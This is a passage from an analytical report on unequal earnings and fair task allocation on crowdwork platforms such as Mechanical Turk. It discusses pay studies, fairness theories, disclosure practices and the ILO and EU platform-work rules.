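The same coefficient can describe very different situations. Splits of 50/50/0 and 66/17/17 both give 0.33, but Carla gets nothing in the first. The coefficient also depends on who counts as a worker. If three people share all the tasks equally, it is 0, but including 97 others who signed up and got nothing raises it to 0.97. A survey of people who have work will therefore miss much of the inequality on a platform with many workers who get no tasks.

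### Earnings on Mechanical Turk

The most detailed record of crowdworkers' pay is now old. Hara and colleagues logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers and found that the median worker earned about $2 an hour. Only 4 per cent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. In the same data, workers differed far more in how much they worked than in what they earned per hour.

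| | Median worker | Average worker | Average divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $1.77 | $3.13 | 1.8 |
| Hours recorded | 6.1 | 54.0 | 8.8 |
| Tasks | 128.5 | 1,302 | 10.1 |
| Total earnings | $11.90 | $95.96 | 8.1 |

Half the workers earned $11.90 or less, so the lower half received at most 6 per cent of the money, and the Gini coefficient for earnings was at least 0.44. One worker did 107,432 tasks, while 135 workers did only one each. CloudResearch's figures for the whole site imply a Gini coefficient of at least 0.65 for tasks, with the most active tenth of workers taking about 74 per cent of them.

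Some of the difference in total earnings comes from how Hara and colleagues collected the data. The median worker used the browser extension for 25 days, but the average was 70, so some workers had longer to accumulate earnings. The volunteers may also have included too few of the most experienced workers, who had their own tools and less need for the extension.

Workers with high hourly pay often earned very little in total. Of the 111 workers who earned more than the minimum wage per hour, half had done 12 tasks or fewer. They may have found a few well-paid surveys and then stopped.

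Counting unpaid time lowers estimates of hourly pay, but it is hard to say by how much. Hara and colleagues write that median pay rises from $1.77 to $3.18 an hour if one ignores unpaid work, but the first figure is a median across workers and the second is a median across tasks. Their totals allow a fairer comparison. Pay for the whole sample is about $1.78 an hour if one counts the time spent on every task, and $2.61 if one leaves out tasks that workers returned unfinished.

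Even this probably overstates the effect of returned tasks. Workers often accepted several tasks at once, so the same minute could count two or three times. Counting each minute once gives $2.60 an hour with returned tasks included. Many of the returned tasks may have been sitting in a queue while the worker did something else. Including gaps of up to a minute between tasks lowers the figure to $2.48. This excludes longer searches for work, so true hourly pay was probably lower.

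Unpaid time also seems to have affected less active workers more. Workers returned 12.8 per cent of all tasks, but the average worker returned 26.5 per cent of their own. The second figure is higher because workers who did few tasks returned a larger share of them.

### Data workers in Egypt

In 2024, Raymond and colleagues surveyed Egyptian workers for DiPLab, a research group that studies digital labour. They posted a questionnaire in Arabic as a paid task on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker. It had 133 questions and took about half an hour. They received 347 complete responses from Microworkers between May and September, and 292 from Clickworker in the second half of August. Another 309 people answered in part. The researchers also held follow-up focus groups, on professional identity with 15 workers and on payment with 11, and followed workers' groups on social media.

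Average monthly earnings from platforms, based on 680 answers, were $58.76, about 40 per cent of Egypt's minimum wage. Of the 599 people who reported their earnings for the previous month, 48.75 per cent had earned less than $30 and 4.18 per cent, about 25 people, had earned more than $300. The number of answers varies by question, so these results do not all describe the same people.

If the average also holds for those 599, the top 4 per cent received at least a fifth of the money and the lower half at most a quarter. This implies a Gini coefficient of at least 0.32. The true value is probably well above that, because the calculation assumes that everyone within an earnings bracket earned the same. It also leaves out people who could not get any tasks, because the survey was itself a task.

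Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, more than the Egyptian average of $1.01. They earned little in total because they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. At 40 hours a week and the same hourly rate, they would have earned about $210 a month, above the minimum wage of roughly $147. Three-quarters said they depended on platform income to pay their bills, and about 40 per cent checked for new work more than once a day, so many would probably have worked longer if they could. But nearly half had another job, so a lack of tasks can't be the only reason for their short hours.

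Earnings also varied greatly from month to month. Raymond and colleagues calculated each person's volatility over three months by dividing the standard deviation of their monthly earnings by the average. The largest group had a volatility above 100 per cent. Someone who earned $50 in one month and nothing in the other two would be in this group, but someone who earned $50 in each of two months and nothing in the third would not.

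The researchers counted missing months as zero earnings, which probably exaggerates volatility. A person who joined a platform last month would appear to have extremely volatile earnings, and most respondents had been on their platforms for less than seven months. Real volatility would also affect measured inequality, because if workers have good months at different times, their earnings are more equal over a year than in any single month.

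Raymond and colleagues write that women earned an average of $49 and men $54 "in the three months prior to taking the survey". These are more likely to be monthly averages than three-month totals, because totals would mean average earnings of only about $18 a month, less than a third of the headline figure.

Raymond and colleagues also state that task allocation algorithms systematically disadvantage less experienced workers. They list this among their preliminary findings on workers' complaints, but they give no figures, do not compare earnings or numbers of tasks by experience, and had no access to the platforms' allocation data. The claim may come from the focus groups, which included questions about algorithms and visibility. One worker, unsure what platforms reward, wondered whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree. The claim is plausible, since some filters exclude people with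 short records, but the study provides no evidence for it beyond workers' reports.

### Hours and knowing which tasks to take

Differences in hours worked are the most obvious alternative explanation for unequal earnings. On Mechanical Turk, mean hours were nearly nine times the median, while mean hourly pay was less than twice the median. Some workers probably wanted to do only an occasional survey.

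Workers also differ in how well they choose tasks. In Hara and colleagues' data, clients paid an average of $11.58 an hour, but a few posted huge numbers of low-paid tasks, and one of these clients posted more than a tenth of all recorded tasks. A worker who could spot the better-paying clients would earn more without being any better at the work.

Savage, Chiang and colleagues (*Becoming the Super Turker*, 2020) tested whether newcomers could learn this. They surveyed workers who had done more than 10,000 tasks and earned above the minimum wage, and derived a simple rule from 68 usable answers. The rule was to work only for clients whose estimated pay on the review site TurkerView was above $8.29 an hour. If there was no estimate, workers were to check the client's fairness score on Turkopticon, and if that was missing too, take only tasks that paid more than 23 cents.

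The researchers then randomly divided 100 newcomers into two groups and gave one group the rule. Median pay fell in both groups, from $2.16 to $1.93 an hour among those who followed the rule and from $1.55 to $1.19 in the control group. The difference between the changes was statistically significant, but only 32 people remained in the analysis. More than half of the newcomers had removed the tracking software before the second stage. The researchers also dropped people who received the rule but ignored it, so the split between the groups was no longer random.

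Tasks that met the rule paid a median of $4.12 an hour, against $2.13 for other tasks, even after counting the time spent searching. However, newcomers may have been unable to take many of the better-paid tasks. Savage and colleagues suggest this as one reason some people did not follow the rule, but they couldn't check because their software did not record qualifications. They also found that 75 per cent of the high earners did not have Masters status, so workers evidently did not need it to earn well, although all of these workers had enough experience to pass the usual filters on approved tasks.

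### Scripts and equipment

Speed also matters on an open list. Some Mechanical Turk workers used scripts, small programs that watched for good tasks and accepted them automatically. In *The unintended consequences of automated scripts in crowdwork platforms*, Xie, Zamani and Checco simulated the effect on other workers. In their model, up to 50 workers shared a batch of up to 500 tasks. Each task took about 30 seconds, and a worker could hold it for a minute before it expired. Workers without scripts accepted one task at a time, while scripts accepted as many as they could.

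The Gini coefficient for completed tasks was about 0.11 when nobody used a script and about 0.46 when a fifth of the workers did. Those workers each completed around 30 tasks, compared with five for everyone else. When 90 per cent used scripts, the coefficient fell back to 0.12 because almost everyone had the same advantage. The scripts also delayed the client's work, since many tasks sat in queues until they expired.

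No worker in this simulation faced a filter or belonged to a selected pool, so a market can become very unequal without any restriction. Xie and colleagues argue that the advantage would then grow, because people who completed more tasks would build the records that filters require. This is likely, but they did not simulate it. They also found no estimate of how many real workers used scripts, so the simulation shows only how large the effect could be. The same problem could arise wherever workers race to claim places, but not where a platform assigns each project to a named person.

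Equipment can have a similar effect. Some workers in Lutz's survey missed tasks because they had only a phone or a slow connection, and Xie and colleagues note that workers have to pay for the advanced features of some scripts. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the difference in earnings comes from equipment. Some of that difference would also be an effect of restricting tasks, because a client who bars phones is limiting who can do the work.

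### Country and gender

A worker's country also affects pay, partly through location filters and partly for other reasons. An Egyptian worker in one focus group said that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad, but this is a single account and may not compare identical tasks. Raymond and colleagues also compare their figure of $1.22 an hour with an average of $4.43 from a 2018 survey by the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. They describe rates as frozen, although these figures would mean a fall of more than 70 per cent. The two surveys covered different countries and platforms, so comparing them doesn't establish how pay changed or how much of the gap is due to location filters. Slower payment, language and the mix of platforms could all contribute to the gap.

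Gender is easier to study because clients on Mechanical Turk normally couldn't see it. Litman, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *The persistence of pay inequality*, analysed nearly five million research tasks completed by 22,271 workers, excluding tasks restricted to one gender. Women still earned 10.5 per cent less an hour than men, a gap of 60 cents. Differences in the advertised pay of the tasks they chose accounted for 14 cents, and family circumstances, experience and other recorded factors for another 14. Litman and colleagues attribute the remaining 32 cents to speed, but they inferred this and did not measure it directly.

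In *The Gender Wage Gap in an Online Labour Market*, Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues (2023) found a larger gap, about 20 per cent, among 1,805 workers who used the same browser extension as those in the earlier wage study. The researchers inferred gender from first names. Men and women chose similar tasks, but women took an average of 2.25 minutes per task and men 1.95. Women also took longer breaks between tasks and did fewer in a row. Accounting for these working patterns roughly halved the gap that remained after controlling for task type and experience.

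In a follow-up survey of 711 of these workers, the gap appeared only among people with children. Mothers completed 80 fewer tasks per session than fathers and took 1.33 minutes longer between tasks. This suggests that interruptions at home slow women down, which would lower their hourly pay even if every task were open to everyone.

The two studies disagree about whether women choose lower-paid tasks. Litman and colleagues had 12 times as many workers, so they could detect a smaller difference. They studied only research tasks, while most tasks in the other dataset came in large batches, where working without a break matters more.

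The gender pay gap varies by platform and country. In *The Gender Pay Gap in the Platform Economy*, Abendroth (2020) found that fathers earned more an hour than mothers and childless people on a German marketplace for writing and translation, but not on a German microtask platform. In Egypt, women earned about 9 per cent less than men but worked about 9 per cent fewer hours, so their hourly pay seems to have been almost the same as men's.

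### Separating the effect of restriction

Restricting tasks can also reduce the hours people work, so differences in hours are not an entirely separate explanation for unequal income. Someone may log off after two hours because they have other plans or because they are not eligible for any open task. A study that compares only people who worked equally long would miss the second effect and underestimate how much restriction affects income.

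To separate the causes of income inequality, researchers would need to know which tasks were available when, which workers could see and accept them, who took them, and how long they spent working and waiting. They would also need each worker's country, equipment, scripts and past record, and data on workers who got no tasks. Platforms hold much of this information, but outsiders usually see only the tasks that workers complete.

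Even with complete records, comparing workers who pass a filter with those who don't wouldn't isolate the filter's effect on earnings, because those who pass may be faster or more determined. Researchers could instead track the same workers before and after they pass. If a worker's earnings jump in the week they reach 5,000 approved tasks, while those of similar workers at 4,500 do not, the worker's country, gender or laptop can't explain the jump. Skill is also unlikely to explain it, since skill usually improves gradually.

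This comparison would show how much one worker gains from access, but not how access affects inequality overall. If a client admits Carla and she gets 20 photographs that would have gone to Asha, comparing Carla with another newcomer shows Carla's gain but misses Asha's loss. A better experiment would randomly choose whole batches of tasks to open to more people, then compare how earnings are spread across all the workers who wanted those tasks.

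No study appears to have done either. Hara and colleagues knew which filters each task had, but not which workers could pass them or who used scripts. Litman and colleagues could compare workers by experience, but not by the tasks open to them. Raymond and colleagues relied on workers' own answers, and the simulation of scripts had no filters.

Restricting tasks to selected workers probably explains some of the inequality in hourly pay on Mechanical Turk, but much less of the inequality in total earnings. The median pay on tasks that required a certain number of approvals was about 1.6 times the median for all tasks. In Litman and colleagues' data, advertised pay was only 10 to 12 per cent higher for workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks than for those with up to 100. Filters alone do not explain either difference, and both are small compared with the differences in total earnings.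 About half the tasks that Hara and colleagues recorded had no filter, so most people could keep working if they accepted low pay.

The causes of unequal earnings could be very different on platforms that invite people to projects. A Mindrift worker who waits three months for a task earns nothing from the platform during that time, however fast they work or however many hours they have free. Access to projects could well be the main cause on such platforms, but they have not published the data needed to test this.

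## What makes a restriction fair or unfair

Unequal earnings are not always unfair. Carla has no reason to complain if Asha earns more because Asha wants to work longer hours, but she does if she earns less because one client's coding error pushed her approval rate below 99 per cent. Fairness depends on how each worker came to have more or less work, which measures of inequality don't show.

### Procedure, opportunity and outcome

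A client or platform follows a fair procedure if it applies the same rule to everyone and gets its facts right. Mechanical Turk did not meet this standard when it still listed a worker in Virginia long after the worker had moved to California. According to Hooker's *Fairness* (2005), the idea that fairness simply means applying rules equally and impartially is very popular. On that view, a filter that requires 5,000 approved tasks is fair as long as the software counts them correctly.

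*What is equal opportunity?* (Fishkin, 2014), an introduction to the book *Bottlenecks*, uses winter sports to show that impartial selection does not guarantee everyone an equal chance. The United States has only two tracks for luge and bobsleigh, so most Americans have little chance to train, even if the judges at the trials are impartial. The book also borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a "warrior society", in which a hereditary caste of warriors has all the wealth and prestige. Reformers open the caste to anyone who wins an athletic contest at 16, but the warriors' children win because they have had better food and years of training.

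A newcomer blocked by a 5,000-task filter is in a similar but less serious position. The procedure is fair, but the newcomer has not yet had the opportunity to pass. Unlike someone disadvantaged by their childhood, the newcomer can make up for this by building a record over a few months.

Fair outcomes are harder to define. *Incentivizing Distributive Fairness for Crowdsourcing Workers* (Qiu, Squicciarini and Hanrahan, 2019) defines them as a consistent ratio between workers' labour and their pay. If Asha labels 60 photographs and Carla labels 20, each for ten cents a photograph, the outcome is fair by this definition. But the paper's model measures unfairness by how much workers' payments vary, so equal payments would be fairer by that measure.

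Neither measure covers workers who get no work, because they have no ratio between labour and pay to compare. A platform could pay fairly for every task and still distribute the tasks unfairly. Qiu and colleagues do recognise that blocking some workers and reserving better-paid tasks for others makes it hard to get started and adds to a sense of unfairness. Borromeo and colleagues (2017) consider fairness in task assignment as well as in completion time and payment.

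### The case for restriction

The argument that clients may reserve tasks for proven workers has three premises:

1. Clients may choose whom they hire.
2. A worker's record is relevant evidence of how well they will work.
3. Reliable workers have earned priority.

*The Anti-Bottleneck Principle in Employment Discrimination Law* (Fishkin, 2014) explains that American employers can generally hire and fire for any reason, including to favour their friends, unless the law forbids that particular reason, as it does with race and sex. Fishkin thinks a duty to justify every hiring criterion would be too intrusive. Such a duty would be even more intrusive for a client spending $10 to have 100 photographs labelled.

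A choice can be legal and still unfair. Fishkin cites research by Pauline Kim in which 89 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that American law forbids firing someone out of personal dislike. He suggests that people's commitment to equal opportunity goes further than the law.

A client's freedom to choose workers also doesn't automatically extend to the platform. If one client ignores Carla, she can look for others. A platform that keeps her on a waiting list or blocks her account decides for every client, including any who would have hired her.

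Some records are a better guide to the quality of a worker's output than others. On Mechanical Turk, the approval rate became a poor guide, while some vetted lists remained good ones. But even an accurate record depends on earlier access to work. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) argues that the data used to judge merit mix effort and talent with past opportunities in ways that are hard to separate. A worker with 5,000 approvals may be unusually diligent, or may have joined earlier, had a faster connection or lived in a country where more tasks were available.

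If experienced workers label photographs more accurately, a client has a good reason to look at workers' records, even if those workers were lucky to get their experience. But the client can't also claim that the records show who deserves the work without considering how workers got them.

The claim that reliable workers have earned priority is most convincing when worker and client have a history. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller gives the example of someone who needs an onion. A neighbour they have helped may owe them one, but very few other people do. Similarly, if Asha has labelled a client's photographs well for a year, that client might owe her the first chance at the next batch. It is harder to see why a client she has never worked for would owe her anything, especially as her earlier clients have already paid her.

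Promises can also give workers a claim to certain treatment. In the Upwork experiment where freelancers were told that "top performers" would be invited back at higher pay, anyone who worked hard for that reason could fairly expect the client to choose on performance. A platform that urges newcomers to build a record makes a similar but vaguer promise. If it suddenly abolished its filters, workers who had just spent 200 hours qualifying would have some reason to feel cheated. However, keeping the filters for their sake would require everyone who joined later to spend the same 200 hours.

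### The case against restriction

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Many people depend on access to tasks.
2. Access to something people depend on should turn on criteria that are relevant and that people can meet on reasonable terms.
3. Many filters and pools fail one of these tests or both.

Workers vary a great deal in how much they depend on platform income. Three-quarters of the Egyptian workers in Raymond and colleagues' survey relied on it to pay bills, while a person who fills in a survey once a week loses little if a client turns them away. Even workers who rely on the income need enough tasks, but seldom any particular one. Dependence is therefore a reason to object to losing access to much of the available work, but not to every filter.

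The most common objection to the second premise is that no one is owed a task. A client could cancel the job without wronging anybody, so it seems odd that giving the job to Asha could wrong Carla.

Broome (1991) argues in *Fairness* that fairness is about how people are treated relative to one another. In his view, if two people have equal claims to something, giving it to neither is perfectly fair, but giving it to only one of them is not. So a client who could fairly have cancelled a job might still hand it out unfairly.

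However, Broome's theory covers only people who have a claim to something, meaning a reason to receive it that comes from a duty owed to them personally. Carla probably has a claim to be considered for a project if a client asked her to complete unpaid training for it, but probably not if she merely noticed it on a list.

Fishkin argues that people are better off with many paths open to them, and that no single requirement should control access to too many of them. He would apply this even to people who failed a fair test through their own fault. His argument doesn't require anyone to be owed anything, so it gives platforms and clients a reason to loosen a requirement that shuts people out of most work, even if no individual worker can say that a particular client has wronged them.

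People can also disagree about what counts as "reasonable terms". A medical licence takes years to earn, but a client who needs a doctor's judgement can reasonably ask for one. The effort needed to meet a requirement should be in proportion to what the client learns from it about the work. A ten-minute paid reading test for a reading task easily meets this standard, but requiring two hundred hours of unrelated microtasks before a worker can label photographs does not, particularly when the evidence for such a high threshold is weak.

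Masters status on Mechanical Turk was a relevant criterion, but workers had no clear way to earn it. By 2024, most workers could meet the common 95 per cent approval threshold, but it gave clients almost no information about them.

### When many clients use the same rule

Fishkin calls a requirement a bottleneck when people must meet it to reach a wide range of opportunities. Its severity depends on how strict it is and how widely employers use it. People with poor credit can work elsewhere if one employer in a large labour market checks applicants' credit histories, but they have few options if most employers do. Fishkin separately asks whether the requirement is legitimate, which in hiring depends mainly on whether it predicts good work. The case for loosening a bottleneck is strongest when it is both severe and arbitrary.

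A 99 per cent approval filter is very strict because it excludes every worker below the threshold, but it is less clear how widespread it was. In Hara and colleagues' data from Mechanical Turk, about 38 per cent of tasks had some kind of approval-rate filter, twice as many as required a minimum number of approved tasks. But tasks that required a minimum number paid much better, so that requirement may have been the more serious bottleneck even though it was rarer. Fishkin notes that some jobs are so bad that access to them counts for little.

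When many clients use the same rule, they wrongly exclude the same workers. Suppose 20 clients each use a screen that wrongly excludes a tenth of good workers. The table compares what happens to 1,000 good workers if the clients' mistakes are unrelated and if all 20 use the same threshold.

| | Unrelated screens | Same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of clients that exclude a good worker | 2 | 2 |
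| Good workers whom every client excludes | Almost certainly 0 | 100 |
| Good workers whom every client accepts | About 122 | 900 |

The clients make the same number of mistakes whether they use unrelated screens or the same threshold, but with the same threshold, 100 people lose all their work instead of almost every worker losing a little.

Jain and colleagues call this problem "algorithmic monoculture", which arises when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar data or models. They draw on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who call the result "systemic exclusion" and consider it unfair even when most of the decisions are accurate.

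Creel and Hellman don't think an arbitrary rule wrongs anyone just by being arbitrary. A client that picks workers by a silly rule mainly hurts its own interests, and it has no general duty to workers to pursue those interests well. But when the same rule shuts someone out across a whole sector, the exclusion needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. A useful rule has some justification, though it may not be enough if the harm is great.

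The mass rejection by AI Insights shows how this could happen with a 99 per cent threshold. If those rejections pushed a worker just below the threshold, every client that then required 99 per cent unknowingly repeated AI Insights' mistake. Those clients could learn almost nothing about the worker from the missing fraction of a point. One client could defend its threshold as a quick way to shorten a list, but that is a weak reason to close a large part of the market to someone because of another client's error.

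Creel and Hellman suggest choosing at random between screening methods that work about equally well. On a microtask platform, some tasks might use the approval rate and others a short test, so that a good worker who failed one could pass the other. The table shows that other workers would be worse off, since far fewer would have access to every client. Varying the screens would spread the existing work among more workers but would not create more.

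The combined effect is hard to blame on any single client. Fishkin applies his principle to every institution whose choices affect people's opportunities, and says an employer that drops an unnecessary requirement makes the bottleneck slightly less severe. A platform can do far more, because it decides which options clients can choose from. It can also spread the cost of testing. Zhang and colleagues paid about $43 for each good worker they found, which is too much for a $10 job but might be worthwhile for a platform that shares the results with thousands of clients. But if all those clients relied on the same test, it would become a new bottleneck, and workers would need a chance to retake it or another way to qualify.

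Some people would leave the problem to the market, arguing that clients who hire good workers below the 99 per cent threshold will get a bargain and other clients will copy them. Fishkin replies that the same argument would count against all antidiscrimination law. That may persuade people who support such laws, but it doesn't show that the market would fail here. A better reply is that clients can't tell which workers below the threshold are good without testing them, and on a small job the test would cost more than the bargain would save.

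### When a lottery would be fairer

Broome's full principle is that people's claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength. A batch of 100 photographs is easy to divide, so workers with equal claims to it should get equal shares. Minimum-share guarantees partly achieve this. A single place on a project can't be divided, but a lottery can give everyone with an equal claim the same chance of getting it.

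Piller stresses that Broome considers a lottery only second best, because one person still gets the place and the others get nothing. Leaving the place empty would be perfectly fair, but it would waste work that somebody could have done and been paid for. Here the benefit of filling the place outweighs fairness.

Like a lottery, an open list allocates places without regard to merit, but it is a poor substitute because it favours the fastest workers. A platform could remove most of the advantage of speed, without excluding anyone who is eligible now, by collecting requests for ten minutes and then drawing names.

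Asha's accuracy gives the client a good reason to choose her, but it doesn't give her a stronger claim in Broome's sense, because the client doesn't owe her the job for being accurate. Unpaid training could create such a claim. Suppose Asha has done three hours of it for a project, Carla has done one, and only one place is left. If their claims are in proportion to their hours, Broome's weighted lottery would give Asha a 75 per cent chance and Carla a 25 per cent chance.

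Hooker objects to weighted lotteries with a case in which one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. Giving the second person even a one-in-a-thousand chance seems wrong. Piller agrees that the much stronger claim should win, but argues that Broome's theory allows for this, because passing over a strong claim is more unfair than passing over a weak one. A weighted lottery seems much better when claims are almost equal. If Asha had trained for 60 minutes and Carla for 58, giving Carla no chance would be harsh.

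Kirkpatrick and Eastwood object that the right weights are almost impossible to work out. Sharadin replies that this does not affect Broome's account of what fairness requires. In practice, a platform would still have to decide whether an hour of training counts as much for a fast worker as for a slow one, and whether needing the money strengthens a worker's claim. Paying everyone for the training would be simpler and would remove much of the reason for the lottery.

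### Five test cases

Suppose two equally able workers apply to a project, one the day before its pool closes and the other the day after. The later applicant is excluded for a reason unrelated to ability and can do nothing about it. The client may still have a good reason to close the pool, such as the cost of training more people than it needs. The exclusion seems acceptable if the project lasts two weeks, since somebody has to miss out and the loss is small. It is much harder to justify if the pool supplies most of a platform's work for years. Whenever someone leaves, the client could draw a replacement at random from qualified applicants, which would be fairer to newcomers and keep the pool the same size.

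A native-speaker requirement is fair when the client wants to know how native speakers react, for example whether a chatbot's Welsh sounds natural to people who grew up with the language. But often the client only needs someone fluent. A person who learned Welsh as an adult can do that work but can never meet the requirement. A language test would be more relevant and would give that person a chance to qualify. It might also be more reliable than taking people's word for it, as Prolific does. Fishkin similarly would keep English requirements for jobs that need English, drop them where it matters little, and give people more opportunities to learn it.

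A platform that bans a country because some of its workers committed fraud punishes honest workers there for what others did. Suppose a tenth of the accounts from that country are fraudulent. The ban shuts out nine honest people for every cheat, and none of them can get back in by doing good work. It may also miss many of the cheats, who can buy accounts registered elsewhere. Fishkin describes American courts that struck down blanket bans on employing people with criminal convictions. Some indicated that a narrower ban linking particular crimes to particular jobs would be acceptable. The case against a country ban is stronger, because those workers have not been convicted of anything. A short suspension while the platform investigates could be fair if it has no quicker way to stop serious losses, but after that it should check individual accounts.

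It is hardly unfair for a survey of people aged 18 to 25 to exclude a 40-year-old, even though they can't change their age. Age is part of what the client is studying, and another client will want people in their forties. So the second premise against restriction is too strong. A criterion that people can't meet may be fair if the task needs it and it excludes them from only a small part of the work. The same filter would be much less defensible if the client used it on the assumption that young people are better with computers, because a skills test could measure that directly. Even well-justified age filters could become a problem if nearly all clients wanted the same age group.

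The last case is a small client who sends every job to the same ten trusted workers. Fishkin discusses a lawsuit over a similar practice, brought against a small Korean-owned cleaning company in Chicago that hired only by word of mouth. Almost all its workers were Korean immigrants, a group that made up 3 per cent of the local labour market. The court accepted that the company recruited this way because it was cheap. The judge, Richard Posner, added that such businesses often give immigrants their first chance to advance. Fishkin finds this plausible but debatable, and points out that if most employers in a segregated society hired this way, outsiders would have almost no chance of work.

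By the same reasoning, a client with a few hundred photographs a year can keep its list. It avoids having to test strangers, it may owe something to people who have served it well, and those it leaves out lose very little. A client that posted a tenth of all the tasks on a platform would need a much better reason to do the same. Small clients' lists could also shut out many workers if the lists overlap. If 500 clients each found their own ten people, up to 5,000 workers would have a regular client, but if they all copied the same list, ten people would get all of these clients' tasks, even though each client had only rehired workers it trusted.

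## Disclosing how tasks are allocated

Workers can challenge an unfair restriction only if they know about it. A worker who misses tasks because a platform has the wrong address on file could get it corrected, but would first have to find out that location affects who gets tasks and which address the platform has.

A platform can choose among four levels of detail when it discloses how it allocates tasks. Suppose Carla has gone a month without an offer from a platform that ranks workers by approval rate, skills test score and how quickly they reply to messages.

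| What the platform discloses | What it might tell Carla | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses an automated system | Software helps decide who gets offers | Ask how it works, or complain to a regulator |
| The criteria | The software looks at approval rate, test score and reply speed | Check her data for mistakes and ignore everything else |
| How much each criterion counts | 60, 30 and 10 per cent | Work on whatever would help her most |
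| Why it refused her | It has her test score down as 50 per cent | Show that she scored 80 |

Knowing how much each criterion counts could save a worker a lot of effort. If clients have rejected 16 of her 400 submissions, her approval rate is 96 per cent, and she would need 134 approvals in a row to reach 97 per cent. That increase would add 0.6 points to her total out of 100, while raising her test score by ten percentage points would add three points.

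She still wouldn't know whether three points were enough, because her rank also depends on everyone else's scores. To find out, she would need the lowest total that recently earned an offer. Even a full explanation may give her nothing to correct if other people scored higher.

### What platforms disclose now

Workers and clients on Figure Eight, a platform that is now part of Appen, could know little about how tasks were allocated. Figure Eight recruited many of its workers through outside websites called channels, some of which mainly paid people to click on advertisements. Researchers surveyed 60 workers from each of the five most popular channels, and some from NeoBux and Swagbucks said that the channel had given them the task and they couldn't choose another. The channels did not publish how they decided who got which task.

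Clients also lacked some information about pay. The researchers paid 50 cents per survey, but workers who came through Swagbucks received only 20 cents. Figure Eight showed clients the channel's commission only after the work was finished, so a client who wanted to pay a fair wage couldn't be sure they were doing so.

Figure Eight's own channel, Elite, was more open. Workers could search for tasks themselves, and the channel sorted workers into three levels, for accuracy of at least 70, 80 and 85 per cent. But they first had to answer at least 100 test questions correctly without pay, and knowing exactly what Elite required did not make the requirement fair.

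Ratings by Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, suggest that good disclosure is still rare. Fairwork gave 16 online work platforms a score out of ten. To earn one of the points, a platform must tell workers how it allocates work, including whether it uses algorithms, have a policy against discrimination, and consult workers before making major changes to its allocation methods. Only ComeUp, Creative Words and Terawork earned this point. Creative Words sells translation and the other two are freelance marketplaces, so none is mainly a microtask platform.

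Besides these three platforms, Remotasks and the translation platform Translated published clearer information about how they allocate work, including their automated systems, but Fairwork did not award them the point. To earn it, a platform must also have a proper appeals process, and Fairwork gives no credit where it finds no evidence.

Published policies also guarantee little in practice. Fairwork surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries, and 40 per cent did not know about appeals processes. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, raised its Fairwork score from one point to eight after rewriting its terms, which now promise regular audits of its job-matching algorithms for bias. Fairwork says someone needs to check whether the new rules help workers.

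Raymond and colleagues, who surveyed data workers in Egypt, recommend that platforms be more open about the criteria they use to allocate tasks to particular workers or groups. This would help people like the worker who wondered whether to stop mentioning an engineering degree. The recommendation does not cover the weights given to the criteria or individual refusals. The researchers also want platforms to set up mediation for disputes, which would work much better if workers knew the reasons for decisions.

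### Arguments against disclosure

Platforms could object that workers would game disclosed criteria. If reply speed counts, a worker can write a script that replies instantly. If the number of completed tasks counts, workers may do thousands of one-cent tasks, so disclosure could increase qualification labour.

How much harm disclosing a criterion does depends on the criterion. If workers practise for a test that closely resembles the job, the client benefits. A platform has to keep secret the answers to hidden test questions and the signs it uses to detect fraud, but it can still tell workers, for example, that accuracy on hidden questions makes up half their score.

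Filters based on people's own answers are harder to disclose safely. If Prolific announced that a study was only for people with diabetes, some participants would probably claim to have it. The platform could publish the filters after the study closed, although a few people might then change their profiles for the next one. Approval rates don't have this problem because the platform calculates them itself.

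Keeping allocation criteria secret doesn't stop workers from trying to game them. Some of the Bangladeshi workers Rahman and Sultana interviewed took dozens of low-paid jobs because they believed this would make them more visible. Without disclosure, workers act on rumours, and those with experienced friends or a good forum have an advantage. No study appears to have measured how much disclosure would increase gaming on microtask platforms.

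A second objection is that a ranking formula may be a trade secret. This is a good reason not to publish computer code or the details of a model that took years to develop, but a much weaker reason to hide the main criteria and their rough weights. A competitor who learns that the approval rate counts for 60 per cent still doesn't know how the platform checks identities or predicts who will do good work. Prolific already lists many client filters in its guide for programmers.

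The objection I find hardest to answer on workers' behalf would be that disclosure may not change anything.

If 1,000 people want 100 places, 900 will miss out however much the platform tells them. Remotasks told its Kenyan workers it was ending operations in their country, but they couldn't do anything about it. Complaining can also be risky. One worker told Raymond and colleagues that people who protested together about lower rates "took a ban".

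Still, a worker who knows that no offers are coming can look for work elsewhere instead of waiting for months. Unions, journalists and regulators can also use published criteria to challenge a rule that no individual worker could change. Disclosure therefore helps workers most when someone has the power to act on the information.

### The ILO convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted Convention 193, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*, on 12 June 2026. It covers online work as well as delivery and taxi apps. It binds only countries that ratify it, and comes into force 12 months after the ILO registers two ratifications, so it can't bind any country before June 2027.

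Under Article 13, platforms must tell workers before engaging them that they use automated systems to monitor, evaluate or make decisions about work. They must also explain how far these systems affect access to work. A platform could probably comply by saying that software largely determines who gets projects, without naming any of the criteria.

Article 15 also lets a worker ask for a written explanation when an automated system makes a significant decision that harms their access to work. But workers have a right to a review only of decisions about unpaid money, suspended or deactivated accounts, and termination. If Carla learned that she had lost projects because of a wrong test score, she could ask the platform to correct her data under Article 16, but she would have no right to a review of the decision not to give her those projects.

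Governments can also weaken these rights. They can consider whether a worker is an employee or a contractor when they implement Article 15, and most microtask workers are contractors. Article 24(4) requires them to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. One country might apply this only to computer code, while another might let platforms keep their weights secret.

### The EU directive

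The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires much more detail. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their automated decision-making systems and the relative importance of each. They must also explain how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences decisions. Workers should get a short version of this information by their first working day and can request a detailed one. Applicants should get information about any automated selection process before it starts.

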